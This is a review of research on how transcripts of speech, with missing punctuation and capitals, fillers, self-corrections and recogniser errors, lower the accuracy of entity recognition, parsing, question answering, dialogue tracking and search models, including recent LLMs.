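The relation scores are consistent with the earlier study. On recogniser output, dropping the commas lowered them by 17.5% and relying on pauses lowered them by 22%. The entity scores are not consistent with it, since they barely changed with punctuation and rose slightly without commas. Favre and colleagues suspected that the rise came from mismatches between the captions and the spoken words. The evidence that commas matter is stronger for relations than for entities.

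The main experiment tested which automatic punctuation is best for extracting entities and relations. The punctuation program estimated the probability of a full stop or comma after each word and inserted the mark if the probability passed a threshold. The thresholds that gave the most accurate punctuation were 0.27 for full stops and 0.68 for commas. The best thresholds for entities were lower, at 0.09 and 0.50, so the program inserted more marks. On the test data, these thresholds cut the F1 for full stops from 65.1 to 58.0 but raised the entity score from 46.1 to 48.2. A third pair, 0.21 and 0.28, raised the relation score from 17.6 to 18.4. The relation gain was statistically significant, but the entity gain fell just short of significance.

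Punctuation F1 gives similar weight to missing and extra marks, but they affect extraction differently. When the comma was missing from "the president of mexico, vincente fox", the system treated "mexico vincente fox" as one phrase. A missing full stop caused it to merge "his children" with "senators", the first word of the next sentence. In the training data, words that started a sentence were about twice as likely to be names as other words, so with fewer full stops the system missed some names. Extra marks can split a name in two, so the best threshold balances the two kinds of error. That balance varies by task, and the thresholds that were best for entities lowered the relation score to 16.9.

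Favre and colleagues partly attributed the errors to grammatical rules whose developers had assumed punctuation. The rules were applied to an unfamiliar form of text, so a system built for unpunctuated text might avoid some of these errors. Miller's team retrained IdentiFinder without punctuation, which may help explain why its performance dropped so little.

### Large language models

Text without capitals or punctuation should be more familiar to LLMs than to models trained only on clean text, because LLMs also train on informal writing. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families on fully lowercased input. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and by at most 1.7 points on ARC, a set of science questions. The ARC change was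 probably two questions, since the scores change in steps of about 0.85 points. F1 on a later version of SQuAD fell by less than 1.5 points in every model. All capitals did more damage to the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, whose ARC accuracy fell from 47.9% to 41.9%. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, but both scored under 7% on ARC with normal capitals, far worse than guessing, so their stable scores are uninformative.

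Removing punctuation reduced accuracy more on long texts than on short ones. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed punctuation from the input to four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU, which has short questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the model has to find a few facts scattered through pages of irrelevant text. The BABILong result is more relevant to transcripts of calls and meetings, which are often long.

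Language models apparently collect information about a passage at its punctuation marks, so removing the marks can cause errors even where a human reader would lose nothing. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's internal representation of a single word or punctuation mark, and it did best with punctuation and words such as "the". *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that in some layers of GPT-2, a small early model, blanking out only the question mark lowered performance. In a further test, GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and minor words that it classed as unnecessary to the meaning, and accuracy on MMLU still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The deleted words contributed to that fall, so the test does not measure the effect of punctuation alone.

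The problem is probably smaller now. None of the seven models was retrained on lowercase text, yet their scores barely fell, even on SQuAD, where many answers are names. However, question answering is an easier test of this than entity recognition, because the model can use the question to work out what to look for. Capitals still influence how LLMs mark entities. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models of different sizes often labelled capitalised phrases such as "Table 1" and "The University" as named entities. A model that relies this heavily on capitals may well miss lowercase names, but the experiment did not test that.

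*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested the detection of personal data, a task close to entity recognition, on run-on text without punctuation. A Qwen LLM scored an F1 of 0.873, against 0.683 for spaCy and 0.786 for Presidio, a tool that relies on fixed patterns. Without scores for the same text with normal punctuation, these results don't show how much the missing punctuation lowered each system's score. Translation may be more sensitive to missing punctuation. *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026), a paper on Nepali speech, cites a 2023 study in which systems translating between English and German, Japanese or Ukrainian depended heavily on punctuation.

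Changes in the form of a text can lower the scores of larger models too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered multiple-choice questions with typos, extra spaces and similar changes to words. The most harmful change on each test lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters lost 7 to 9 points. These figures are only indirect evidence about transcripts, because newer models have since replaced both commercial ones and typos differ from missing capitals.

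### Misplaced capitals and punctuation

An experiment that only removes capitals and punctuation cannot reproduce the errors that current recognisers make by putting them in the wrong place. These errors could do more harm than missing marks, because a model can learn to manage without capitals, but a wrong capital looks the same as a right one.

Dillitzer and colleagues showed that the position of capitals can change an LLM's answers. Capitalising only the correct answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 29.6% to 44.4%. Capitalising everything except the correct answer lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC from 75.2% to 65.0%, compared with 71.8% when the whole text was in capitals. No recogniser would selectively capitalise text in these ways, so the size of these effects does not apply to transcripts.

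Punctuation errors are also likely to be most common in transcripts of speech that least resembles writing. The punctuation program in *Mark My Words* (2025), which covers several Indian languages, scored 0.79 on formal writing and 0.62 on transcripts of spontaneous speech, where broken-off sentences often leave no obvious place for a full stop. News stories stripped of capitals and punctuation contain no such sentences, so results from them apply more closely to news read aloud than to telephone calls.

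## Tests on accurate transcripts of spontaneous speech

Running a text model on reference transcripts of conversation tests how well it performs on spoken language when every word is transcribed correctly. The results are harder to interpret than those of an ablation experiment, because telephone calls and news stories differ in style, topic, the names they contain and often the annotation rules used.

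### Named entities in conversations and earnings calls

Szymański and colleagues report the largest losses. They trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to find entities in OntoNotes, and tested it on three datasets. One was the OntoNotes test set. Another, SWNE, consists of Switchboard conversations with entity labels in the OntoNotes scheme. The third was a collection of 44 company earnings calls from 2020, about 39 hours in all, which Del Rio, Delworth and colleagues (2021) describe in *Earnings-21*. The human transcribers of these calls wrote down every filler and false start. Szymański's team kept the capitals and punctuation correct but rewrote numbers in the transcripts as words. The F1 scores for the main entity types were:

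| Entity type | OntoNotes | Switchboard (SWNE) | Earnings-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Countries, states and cities | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Organisations | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dates | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Plain numbers | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Ordinals ("first") | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Sums of money | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Products | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reported average, all types | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

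The researchers' conclusion that entity models are "inherently incapable of processing the transcripts of spontaneous speech" is stronger than the scores support. On most entity types, the model did better on Switchboard, where strangers chat without a script, than on the earnings calls, which the researchers themselves say sound heavily scripted. Something other than spontaneity must have lowered the scores on the earnings calls.

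The averages are also misleading, so the scores for individual types are a better guide. The researchers label the averages "micro", which means counting every entity equally, so that the common types matter most, but the reported figures seem to count every type equally. The model scored 0.87 to 0.97 on people, places, organisations and dates, the most common types in OntoNotes, so its micro average there should be around 0.9. In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) got 0.89 on the same test set from a spaCy model built on a smaller version of RoBERTa. The reported figures are instead close to the plain means of the seventeen types that Szymański's team list, which are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.35 for the three datasets. Counting every type equally gives laws and works of art as much weight as people, although the datasets contain only a handful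 of laws and works of art and the model scored 0.02 and 0.00 on them in the earnings calls.

### Error counts on recogniser output

Szymański and colleagues also transcribed the earnings calls with Microsoft's recogniser (15.8% WER) and ran the same entity model on the output. They sorted the results by whether the recogniser had inserted, substituted or deleted a word inside the entity. An entity with several kinds of error appears in more than one column.

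| Result | No error in the entity | Inserted word | Substituted word | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11,408 | 64 | 1,008 | 0 |
| Missed | 3,607 | 47 | 2,649 | 709 |
| Wrong type | 1,383 | 6 | 509 | 0 |
| Partly right | 777 | 42 | 289 | 324 |
| Invented | 1,039 | 784 | 958 | 200 |

Two of the paper's main findings are that the model got 37% of entities wrong when the recogniser made no error in them, and only 6.8% right when the recogniser inserted a word. Both totals include invented entities, which are phrases the model marked where the reference has no entity. For example, the recogniser turned "perishables" into "paris rivers" and the model marked Paris as a place. Inventions are mistakes, but they don't measure how many genuine entities the model got right. Without them, the model got about 34% wrong when the recogniser made no error and about 40% right after an insertion.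 The insertion figure changes so much because 784 of the 943 cases are inventions.

Substituted words caused the largest number of errors. The model recovered about 23% of the entities containing them, again not counting inventions. It still marked a person when the recogniser misspelled "Macklon" as "Macklin", but it missed "Shuang Liu" when the name became "strong will". The figure for deletions is zero because the scoring cannot count an entity as fully correct if one of its words is missing.

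The 34% is probably not strong evidence against entity models, because it does not appear to compare their answers with human labels. Scoring the model on reference transcripts requires labels that do not come from the model, and Earnings-21 has labels that people reviewed. For the error counts, however, the researchers describe running the entity model on both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, then aligning the two. The counts would then measure how much the model's answers changed between the two texts.

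The scores are consistent with the reference labels having come from the model itself. The first column of the table implies an F1 of about 0.72, yet on the reference transcripts of the same calls the model scored above 0.66 on only one of the seventeen listed types. Some of the reference labels also look automatic. One marks "JJ Bistricer", apparently a company's chief operating officer, as an organisation, so the model's answer of "person" counts as an error. The published examples are inconclusive, because in one of them the words "in twenty nineteen" are identical in both texts but are labelled "date" in the reference and "number" in the output. The same model would label them differently only if something else had changed, such as a neighbouring word or the way the year was written when the model first read it. If the reference labels did come from the model, many of the 34% are differences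 of this kind, and the figure does not show how often spontaneous speech causes errors.

### Topic, labels and number format

The F1 scores on reference transcripts do not depend on this question, but they could also be explained by something other than spontaneous speech, such as number format. Models trained on written text will rarely have encountered a year written as "twenty twenty". Earnings calls are full of years, quarters and sums of money, so writing numbers as words would affect them more than most speech. A recogniser that writes digits would avoid this problem, even if the speech were spontaneous.

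Differences in labelling may also be a cause. The model scored zero on ordinals and percentages in Switchboard, but 0.79 and 0.66 on them in the earnings calls. The most likely reason is that the Switchboard labels do not include these types, so every "first" the model marked would have counted as a mistake. Leaving out the two zeros raises the unweighted mean for Switchboard from 0.50 to 0.56.

Earnings-21 has 25 entity types and OntoNotes has 18. Del Rio and colleagues marked items such as numbers, abbreviations and contractions with an in-house tool, marked names of people and organisations with spaCy, and then reviewed the results by hand. In their example, "2021" has the label "year", a type that OntoNotes lacks, so a model trained on OntoNotes would label it a date. Szymański's team do not describe converting one scheme to the other, and without a conversion the model's correct answers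 would have been scored as errors.

Even labels that follow one scheme contain mistakes. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports that a check of OntoNotes corrected the extent or type of about 8% of its entities. Score differences of a few points between datasets can therefore come from the labels alone.

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam avoided most of these problems by using only OntoNotes, which includes some telephone conversation. They took ready-made entity models that had been trained on OntoNotes, from three widely used libraries, and split the test set by genre.

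| Genre | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and magazines | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Broadcast conversation | 88.4 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Blogs | 81.2 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Telephone conversation | 76.7 | 71.2 | 78.4 |

Models scored 12 to 20 points lower on telephone conversation than on news. This loss is large, but much smaller than the 32-point gap between OntoNotes and Switchboard in Szymański's averages. Models also scored 8 to 10 points lower on blogs than on news, even though blogs are written, so much of the loss on telephone calls could come from the change of genre and topic. On broadcast conversation, where presenters and guests talk about the news, the loss was only two or three points.

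The three models had seen a little telephone conversation in training, which probably reduced their losses. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) counts 1,430 names of people, places and organisations in the telephone part of OntoNotes and 52,055 in the newswire part. The telephone scores are also less precise than the news scores because they are based on far fewer names.

Other language tasks show losses of a similar size when the genre changes. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021) tests coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. A leading model of the time lost nearly 15% on new text labeled under the OntoNotes rules. The new text included both speech, such as interviews and video blogs, and writing, such as textbooks and travel guides, so the loss cannot be due to speech alone.

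An older result on Switchboard is much more favourable. Surdeanu, Turmo and Comelles (2005), in *Named entity recognition from spontaneous open-domain speech*, labelled a large part of the collection with six types of entity and tried a range of models. The best came within 5% of a system working on clean text. They appear to have trained their models on Switchboard conversations, whereas Szymański's model was trained on OntoNotes. If so, the two results are compatible, and together they suggest that most of the loss on conversation occurs because models have not been trained on text of that form. The results don't show exactly how much of the loss this explains, because six broad entity types are easier to label than the eighteen in OntoNotes.

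### Parsing telephone conversations

Parsing offers a cleaner comparison of written and conversational training data. A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase, and researchers score it by the F1 of the phrases it finds. In *On the Role of Style in Parsing Speech with Neural Models*, Tran, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained the same parser on about 40,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, about 96,000 Switchboard sentences, or both. They tested each version on human transcripts of other Switchboard conversations, in which linguists had marked the correct phrases.

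| Training sentences | F1 with ELMo | F1 with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Switchboard | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Both | 92.7 | 93.4 |

The parser trained on news scored about 16 points lower than the one trained on conversation. Adding the news sentences to the conversational training data made no significant difference. A score of 93 is high for any kind of text, so the transcripts contained most of what the parser needed. Adding the pitch, loudness and pauses of the recordings raised the score on a separate test set only from 92.9 to 93.0, which also suggests that little information was missing from the transcripts.

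Conversational grammar may not account for all of the 16 points. Switchboard transcripts also lack the capitals and punctuation of a newspaper, and their parse trees use special labels for interjections and for words the speaker then corrected. A parser trained on news has had little or no chance to learn those labels.

Although the parser had to learn sentence structure from speech, written text was still useful for learning word meanings. ELMo and BERT had learned from large amounts of writing, and BERT raised the score by 2.3 points over a parser that learned its word representations from Switchboard alone. Tran and colleagues also tried GloVe, an older kind of word representation. Training it on telephone conversations gave a score of 91.0, and training it on a much larger collection of encyclopaedia and news text gave 91.2.

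Training on conversation also carried over to news far better than the reverse. The researchers further trained the Switchboard parser on only about 8,000 sentences of edited news text that people had read aloud. Its F1 rose from 92.4 to 93.9 on other news sentences but fell from 92.9 to 80.6 on conversation.

Disfluencies made a smaller difference once the parser had been trained on conversation. Nearly two thirds of the test sentences contained an interjection or a correction, and the BERT parser scored 91.9 on those and 94.9 on the rest. Sentence length may explain this 3-point difference. The parser scored 91.1 on sentences of more than ten words and about 96.5 on shorter ones, and sentences with false starts are likely to be longer.

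### Questions with self-corrections

Self-corrections can cause much larger losses in a model that was not trained on them. In *DISFL-QA*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked language experts to rewrite 11,825 questions from SQuAD 2.0 as if the speaker had made a false start and then corrected it. The experts drew each false start from the Wikipedia passage that accompanied the question, so that it would suggest a plausible wrong answer. "In what country is Normandy located?" became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy". T5, a Google language model, correctly answered "France" to the original but "Denmark" to the rewritten version.

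The second version of SQuAD also includes questions that the passage does not answer, which a model should decline. The researchers trained T5 and BERT on ordinary written questions, once with the unanswerable questions and once without them, and tested both versions of each model on the rewritten questions.

| Model and training | Original questions (F1) | Self-corrected questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
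| T5, may decline | 89.6 | 61.6 |
| T5, must answer | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| BERT, may decline | 77.5 | 57.8 |
| BERT, must answer | 89.6 | 78.9 |

The measured effect of disfluencies depends a good deal on whether the model can decline to answer. Models that could decline lost 20 to 28 points, while those that had to answer lost 11 to 13. Most of the additional loss came from refusals. T5 wrongly declined 71 of the answerable questions in their original form and 1,091 in their self-corrected form, while the number it answered wrongly rose only from 150 to 168. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the withdrawn words made answerable questions look like unanswerable ones, many of which also mention something slightly off the topic of the passage.

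The questions kept their meaning, so most of the loss should come from their unfamiliar form, and training on similar questions did recover most of it. Training T5 on 7,182 of the experts' questions raised its score from 61.6 to 86.5, about 3 points below its score on the originals. Training it instead on questions made by simple rules, which inserted a wrong name, verb or adjective from the passage, raised the score to 82.3. Deleting the disfluencies with a program trained on Switchboard recovered only four points.

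This dataset is more demanding than ordinary speech. Every question has a disfluency, more than 90% of the disfluencies are corrections or restarts, and the experts were told to make the questions difficult and to leave out fillers, which are easy to detect. Gupta and colleagues cite Charniak and Johnson's 2001 finding that 5.9% of words in Switchboard are disfluent, and more than half of the disfluencies there are repetitions. The experts also had time to think about each false start, unlike real speakers. A second group of reviewers judged 88.5% of the first drafts natural, and the team revised the rest.

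T5 and BERT are also old models. Phrases like "no wait" probably appeared in the training data of current LLMs, so their performance should drop less on such questions, although a model that misses the correction could still answer with the withdrawn name.

### Conversational phrasing and fillers in large language models

Conversational questions still lower the performance of more recent models, but by less. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five open LLMs of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The study altered questions from six benchmarks in seventeen ways, eleven imitating speech or dictation and six imitating typing errors. Three of the benchmarks contain arithmetic word problems, one asks for short computer programs and two are multiple-choice. Each model answered both the original and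 the altered version of every question, so topic and scoring rules cannot explain the differences.

One of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote the questions to resemble either casual speech or a prepared talk. Nobody spoke them, so the experiment involved no recordings or speech recogniser. The casual versions contained about eight fillers in 69 words, or 12%, compared with the 9.2% that Liu and colleagues counted in telephone conversations.

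The table shows the average change in accuracy across the five models, in percentage points. The paper emphasises relative changes, which are larger, so the 4.6 points lost to conversational phrasing appear there as 7.4%.

| Change to the question | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational phrasing | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.6 | −4.6 |
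| The same, with fillers deleted | −6.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| Prepared-talk phrasing | −2.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Fillers added to the written question | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | −2.2 | −4.5 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Numbers written as words | −0.5 | −5.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Up to three words replaced by soundalikes | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Adding fillers to a written question lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting them from a conversational question did not raise it. The small difference between the first two rows of the table could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that conversational questions have several features that can each cause errors, so errors remain when only one is removed.

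Sentence structure is probably the most important of those features. The written questions averaged 41 words and more than two full stops, while the conversational versions averaged 69 words, fewer than one full stop and eighteen commas. Deleting the fillers still left a long chain of clauses. The researchers read twenty arithmetic problems that Llama had solved in written form but failed in conversational form. It made no arithmetic errors. In eleven cases it misunderstood or dropped one of the facts, and in five it worked through the problem correctly but answered a different final question. In three others, the rewriting had changed the meaning of the problem.

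One of the eleven was about two DVDs that each last for 1,000 plays. They had already been played 356 and 135 times, so they had (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 plays left. In the conversational version, the 1,000-play limit was one clause in a long series. Llama treated the limit as shared by both DVDs and answered 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

Missing punctuation alone does not explain such errors. Removing capitals and punctuation from the written questions lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, though the paper's discussion gives the loss as 1.0 and calls it nearly harmless. The written questions still consisted of separate, complete statements, which a model can often tell apart without full stops. Scores on code fell further, by 4.5 points without capitals and punctuation and by 5.1 with numbers written as words, perhaps because programming instructions depend on exact notation.

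Outside code, writing numbers as words changed accuracy by at most one point. This contrasts with the date and money scores in the earnings calls. Solving a word problem requires only the value of "fifty-two", which LLMs can evidently interpret, whereas entity recognition also requires identifying which type of entity the words form.

Conversational phrasing also lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests, where a model that misinterprets a question can still pick the right option. MMLU-Pro lost 1.6 points, while TruthfulQA lost 4.1, closer to the five to six points lost on the three arithmetic tests and the coding test. Familiarity with published test questions explains little of the effect. The average loss across several kinds of spoken and rewritten question was 9.0 points on GSM8K and 7.1 on GSM1k, a newly written test in the same style.

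### Compression and the survival of words

Some dictation tools pass the transcript to an LLM to tidy or shorten it. Hu and colleagues imitated this by having Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the conversational questions. Compressing them into short textbook questions was worse than leaving them alone, with accuracy falling by 15.3 points on average and by 26.3 on GSM8K. When the model had to keep the facts in order and only tighten the wording, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, about the same as for the conversational questions without rewriting.

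Much of the loss from compression came from changes in meaning. An LLM judged that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning, against 89% of the conversational ones. Among the questions that passed, the relative loss from compression was 14.9% rather than 24.1%, still about twice the loss from conversational phrasing. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that had written the questions, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The experiment did not include commercial dictation tools, and a stronger model would probably preserve the meaning better.

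The researchers looked for one measure that would predict how much each kind of change affected accuracy. The best predictor was the share of the original question's tokens (the words or parts of words that LLMs read) still present after the change. Across eighteen kinds of change, this share had a correlation of +0.79 with the effect on accuracy, compared with −0.28 for the number of new tokens. Compression kept 52% of the original tokens and did the most harm, while replacing words with soundalikes kept 99% and did almost none.

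The correlation does not show that losing tokens causes the errors, because a rewrite that replaces half of the words is also more likely to drop a fact or change the question. Adding fillers kept 95% of the original tokens and still lowered the score by 2.6 points. The self-corrected questions from Gupta and colleagues also kept most of the original words and grew by about four words on average, yet T5's score fell by 28 points on them. Unlike fillers such as "um", those additions named rival answers, so the content of the added words probably matters more than their number. T5's result may not carry over to the newer models, though.

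### Adaptation and reasoning

Further training did not help the LLMs the way it had helped T5. Hu and colleagues gave Llama an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained it to reproduce, on altered questions, the correct answers that the original model had given to the clean versions. Before this training, Llama's accuracy was 60.9% on written questions and 57.2% on conversational ones. A strong version of the adapter closed the gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy on written questions to 58.0%, while conversational accuracy rose only to 58.3%. A weaker version kept accuracy on written questions almost unchanged at 60.3% but lowered conversational accuracy slightly, to 56.5%.

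This is consistent with the results of matched training on parsing and self-corrected questions. The parser and T5 were trained on thousands of human sentences or questions, and had gaps of 16 and 28 points to close. Llama's gap was under four points, and the researchers tried only a few settings of one light method. Llama's training data probably already included conversational text, so an adapter would have less to add.

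Letting a model reason before answering helped more with typing errors than with speech. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy on clean problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. It also eliminated the 7.3-point loss from replacing letters at random and reduced the loss from added fillers from 2.3 points to 1.2. But the loss from conversational phrasing fell only from 6.4 points to 5.5, a difference of one or two problems, and the loss from prepared-talk phrasing stayed at 4.3.

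Reasoning increased the loss on compressed problems from 27.0 points to 33.5. A model can infer that "pazer" means "paper", but it cannot recover a fact that the rewriting left out, so reasoning may lead it to a careful answer to the wrong problem. The test used one small model and 164 problems, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size. Hu and colleagues warn against applying the figures to commercial voice assistants, which use far stronger models.

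## Benchmarks that pair clean text with recogniser output

A paired benchmark tests a text model on every item twice, once as clean text and once as a recogniser's transcript of the same words. The topics and correct answers stay the same, so a fall in the score must come from the transcript. The comparisons between news and telephone calls did not hold these constant. In the published benchmarks, the score falls by about 1% to more than 50% of its clean-text value, and the size of the fall depends more on the task than on the word error rate.

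Researchers can tell which feature of a transcript caused a drop in performance only if the clean and recognised versions differ in one respect. Edited text usually differs from recogniser output in format as well as wording. To measure the effect of misrecognised words alone, researchers need a reference transcript in the same format as the recogniser's output. Many paired benchmarks also start from a written dataset that a person or speech synthesiser reads aloud. Such speech contains hardly any disfluency, so these benchmarks leave out one of the main differences between speech and writing.

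### Written material read aloud

*Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used Google's speech synthesiser to read out the Wikipedia passages of SQuAD and transcribed the audio with CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser, at a WER of 22.7%. The questions stayed in writing. Five question-answering models trained on written passages had an average F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, of 74.5 on the original passages and 55.4 on the transcripts. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 64% to 42%.

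A single misrecognised word could cause a model to answer wrongly even when the transcript still contained the correct answer. In a passage about the United States Census Bureau, the recogniser turned "San Bernardino area" into "San Bernardino harry". The question asked who considers Los Angeles County a separate metropolitan area, and one model answered "riverside san bernardino harry". Li and colleagues think the word "who" led the model to search for a person's name.

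The benchmark understates how much recognition errors reduce accuracy, because the researchers removed every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript. This left 5,351 test questions out of more than 10,000. The models copy their answers from the transcript, so they could not have got any of the removed questions exactly right. Counting those questions would lower the share of exact answers from 42% to little more than 20%.

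Li and colleagues also trained two of the models, BiDAF and Dr.QA, on transcripts. BiDAF's F1 rose from 50.9 to 57.6 and Dr.QA's from 54.5 to 61.2, recovering about a third of what each had lost. The transcript training set was only about half the size of the written one, because the researchers had removed unanswerable questions from it too. A larger set might have recovered more, so the unfamiliar form of transcripts may account for more than a third of the loss.

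For *ASR-GLUE* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2021), six native speakers from the United States read aloud test items from six sentence-understanding tasks. The tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive, how similar two sentences are, whether two questions mean the same, whether a passage answers a question and, in two separate datasets, whether one statement follows from another. A recogniser built with the open-source Kaldi toolkit transcribed the original recordings and two copies with added noise and echo. Average WERs ranged from 12% to 25% on the original recordings and from 27% to 47% on the noisiest.

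BERT's scores fell on all six tasks, and fell further as the noise increased. Scores fell less for people who listened to the recordings, but BERT had only the transcript, so the difference reflects the recogniser's mistakes as well as BERT's handling of them. The researchers plot these scores but don't list them. They also left out sentences with abbreviations, sums of money or unusual names, which recognisers often get wrong, so scores would probably fall further on unselected text.

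Averages over speakers hide large differences between them. On the film reviews with no added noise, the recogniser's WER was 11.5% for one speaker and 38.4% for another, although both read the same sentences. Feng and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy was 27 to 32 points higher for the first speaker. The differences between the two speakers' WERs at the three noise levels also range from 27 to 32 points, to the nearest point, so the paper may have given the wrong figure. Its conclusion that accuracy varied greatly between speakers does not depend on the exact number.

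### Entities and sentiment in natural speech

Natural recordings take more work to use, because someone has to transcribe and label them. For *SLUE*, Shon, Pasad and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark named entities in European Parliament speeches and judge the sentiment of interview clips from YouTube. They trained DeBERTa-L, a successor to BERT, on human transcripts of each kind of speech, then tested it on other human transcripts and on the output of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, whose WER was about 9% to 11%.

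Entity F1 fell from 81.4 to 71.8, while sentiment F1 fell only from 66.8 to 65.5. This is one of the better pairs for isolating recognition errors because the text model was trained on transcripts of the same kind of speech, and the transcripts quoted in the paper are in lower case without punctuation, like the recogniser's output. Entity F1 fell by about one point per point of WER, close to the rough estimate for one-word names. Parliamentary speech is not conversation, though, and the researchers class it as scripted.

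Most of the entity loss came from the wording of the names. A second score, which checks only the types of entity found in each sentence, fell by just 3.5 points, from 85.7 to 82.2. DeBERTa-L often detected that a sentence mentioned a place or an organisation even when the recogniser had misspelled it. When the researchers removed the small language model that helped the recogniser choose likely words, the WER rose by about three points and the entity F1 dropped by another twelve, to 59.7, while the types-only score dropped by less than four. One wrong letter is enough to spoil a name, so these errors would harm an application that looks names up in a database far more than one that only counts how often people mention places.

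Sentiment F1 barely changed even with a weaker recogniser, and was still 63.6 at a WER of about 18% to 21%. Speakers usually give several signs of being pleased or annoyed, so losing one seldom changes the predicted label. The labels may also explain some of this stability. When Shon and colleagues had the sentiment labelled a second time, the new labels matched the originals with an average F1 of only about 63, lower than DeBERTa-L's score on clean transcripts. When people disagree this much about the labels, F1 may be a poor measure of small losses of meaning.

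These results date from 2021. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) reports that models working directly from audio can now find entities in speech better than a cascade can.

### Conversations with a travel agent

A dialogue system has to keep track of what the user wants over many turns. For *How Robust r u?* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people held 107 spoken conversations, with one playing a tourist in San Francisco and the other an agent. The researchers ran TripPy, a BERT-based model that fills in details such as a hotel's area and price range. TripPy had been trained on MultiWOZ, a collection of typed conversations about Cambridge, England.

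TripPy's F1 for these details was 90.8 on typed conversations, 48.6 on human transcripts of the spoken ones and 43.2 when wav2vec 2.0 transcribed the tourist's turns at a WER of 24.1%. Only the last two scores are for the same conversations. Recognition errors lowered F1 by about 5 points, but it was already 42 points lower on the human transcripts than on the typed conversations. As with the earnings calls that Szymański's team studied, a model trained on written text did poorly even on accurate transcripts.

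The 42-point difference reflects a change of city as well as the change to speech. TripPy had learned the names of hotels and restaurants in Cambridge, and the San Francisco database has about three times as many entries. The 5-point difference may understate the effect of recognition errors. A model that already misses most of the details has fewer correct answers for those errors to affect, so a tracker better suited to these conversations could lose more.

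Some requests survived recognition errors because the recogniser kept the one word that the system needs. For example, it wrote "expensive pressure engine" for "expensive price range". In another turn it wrote "is there wholesale in the expensive pressure engine student", which keeps the price but makes it hard to tell that the tourist wants a hotel. By the strictest measure, which requires every detail so far to be right, TripPy's accuracy was 54% on typed conversations and 0.4% on recogniser output.

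Recognition errors did more harm to another part of the system, which decides whether a question needs an answer from the hotel's list of frequently asked questions and, if so, picks the entry. Kim and colleagues found that the system failed mostly by not detecting such questions. The recogniser transcribed one of them as "can you tell me how much parking coast".

### Spoken questions and spoken archives

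The contrast between tasks is sharpest in search. In *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) turned written search questions into speech with a synthetic American voice and transcribed them with wav2vec 2.0, but kept the passages as written text. They tested two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A dense retriever based on BERT converts questions and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares those lists.

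The dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top five for 66.3% of written questions from Google users, but for only 41.9% when the questions were transcribed at a WER of 20.7%. BM25 fell from 40.9% to 23.3%, so matching by meaning gave only a little protection. The recogniser often misspelled rare words, including names needed to find the answer. When "who is the owner of reading football club" becomes "who is the owner of retting football club", nothing else in the question identifies the club.

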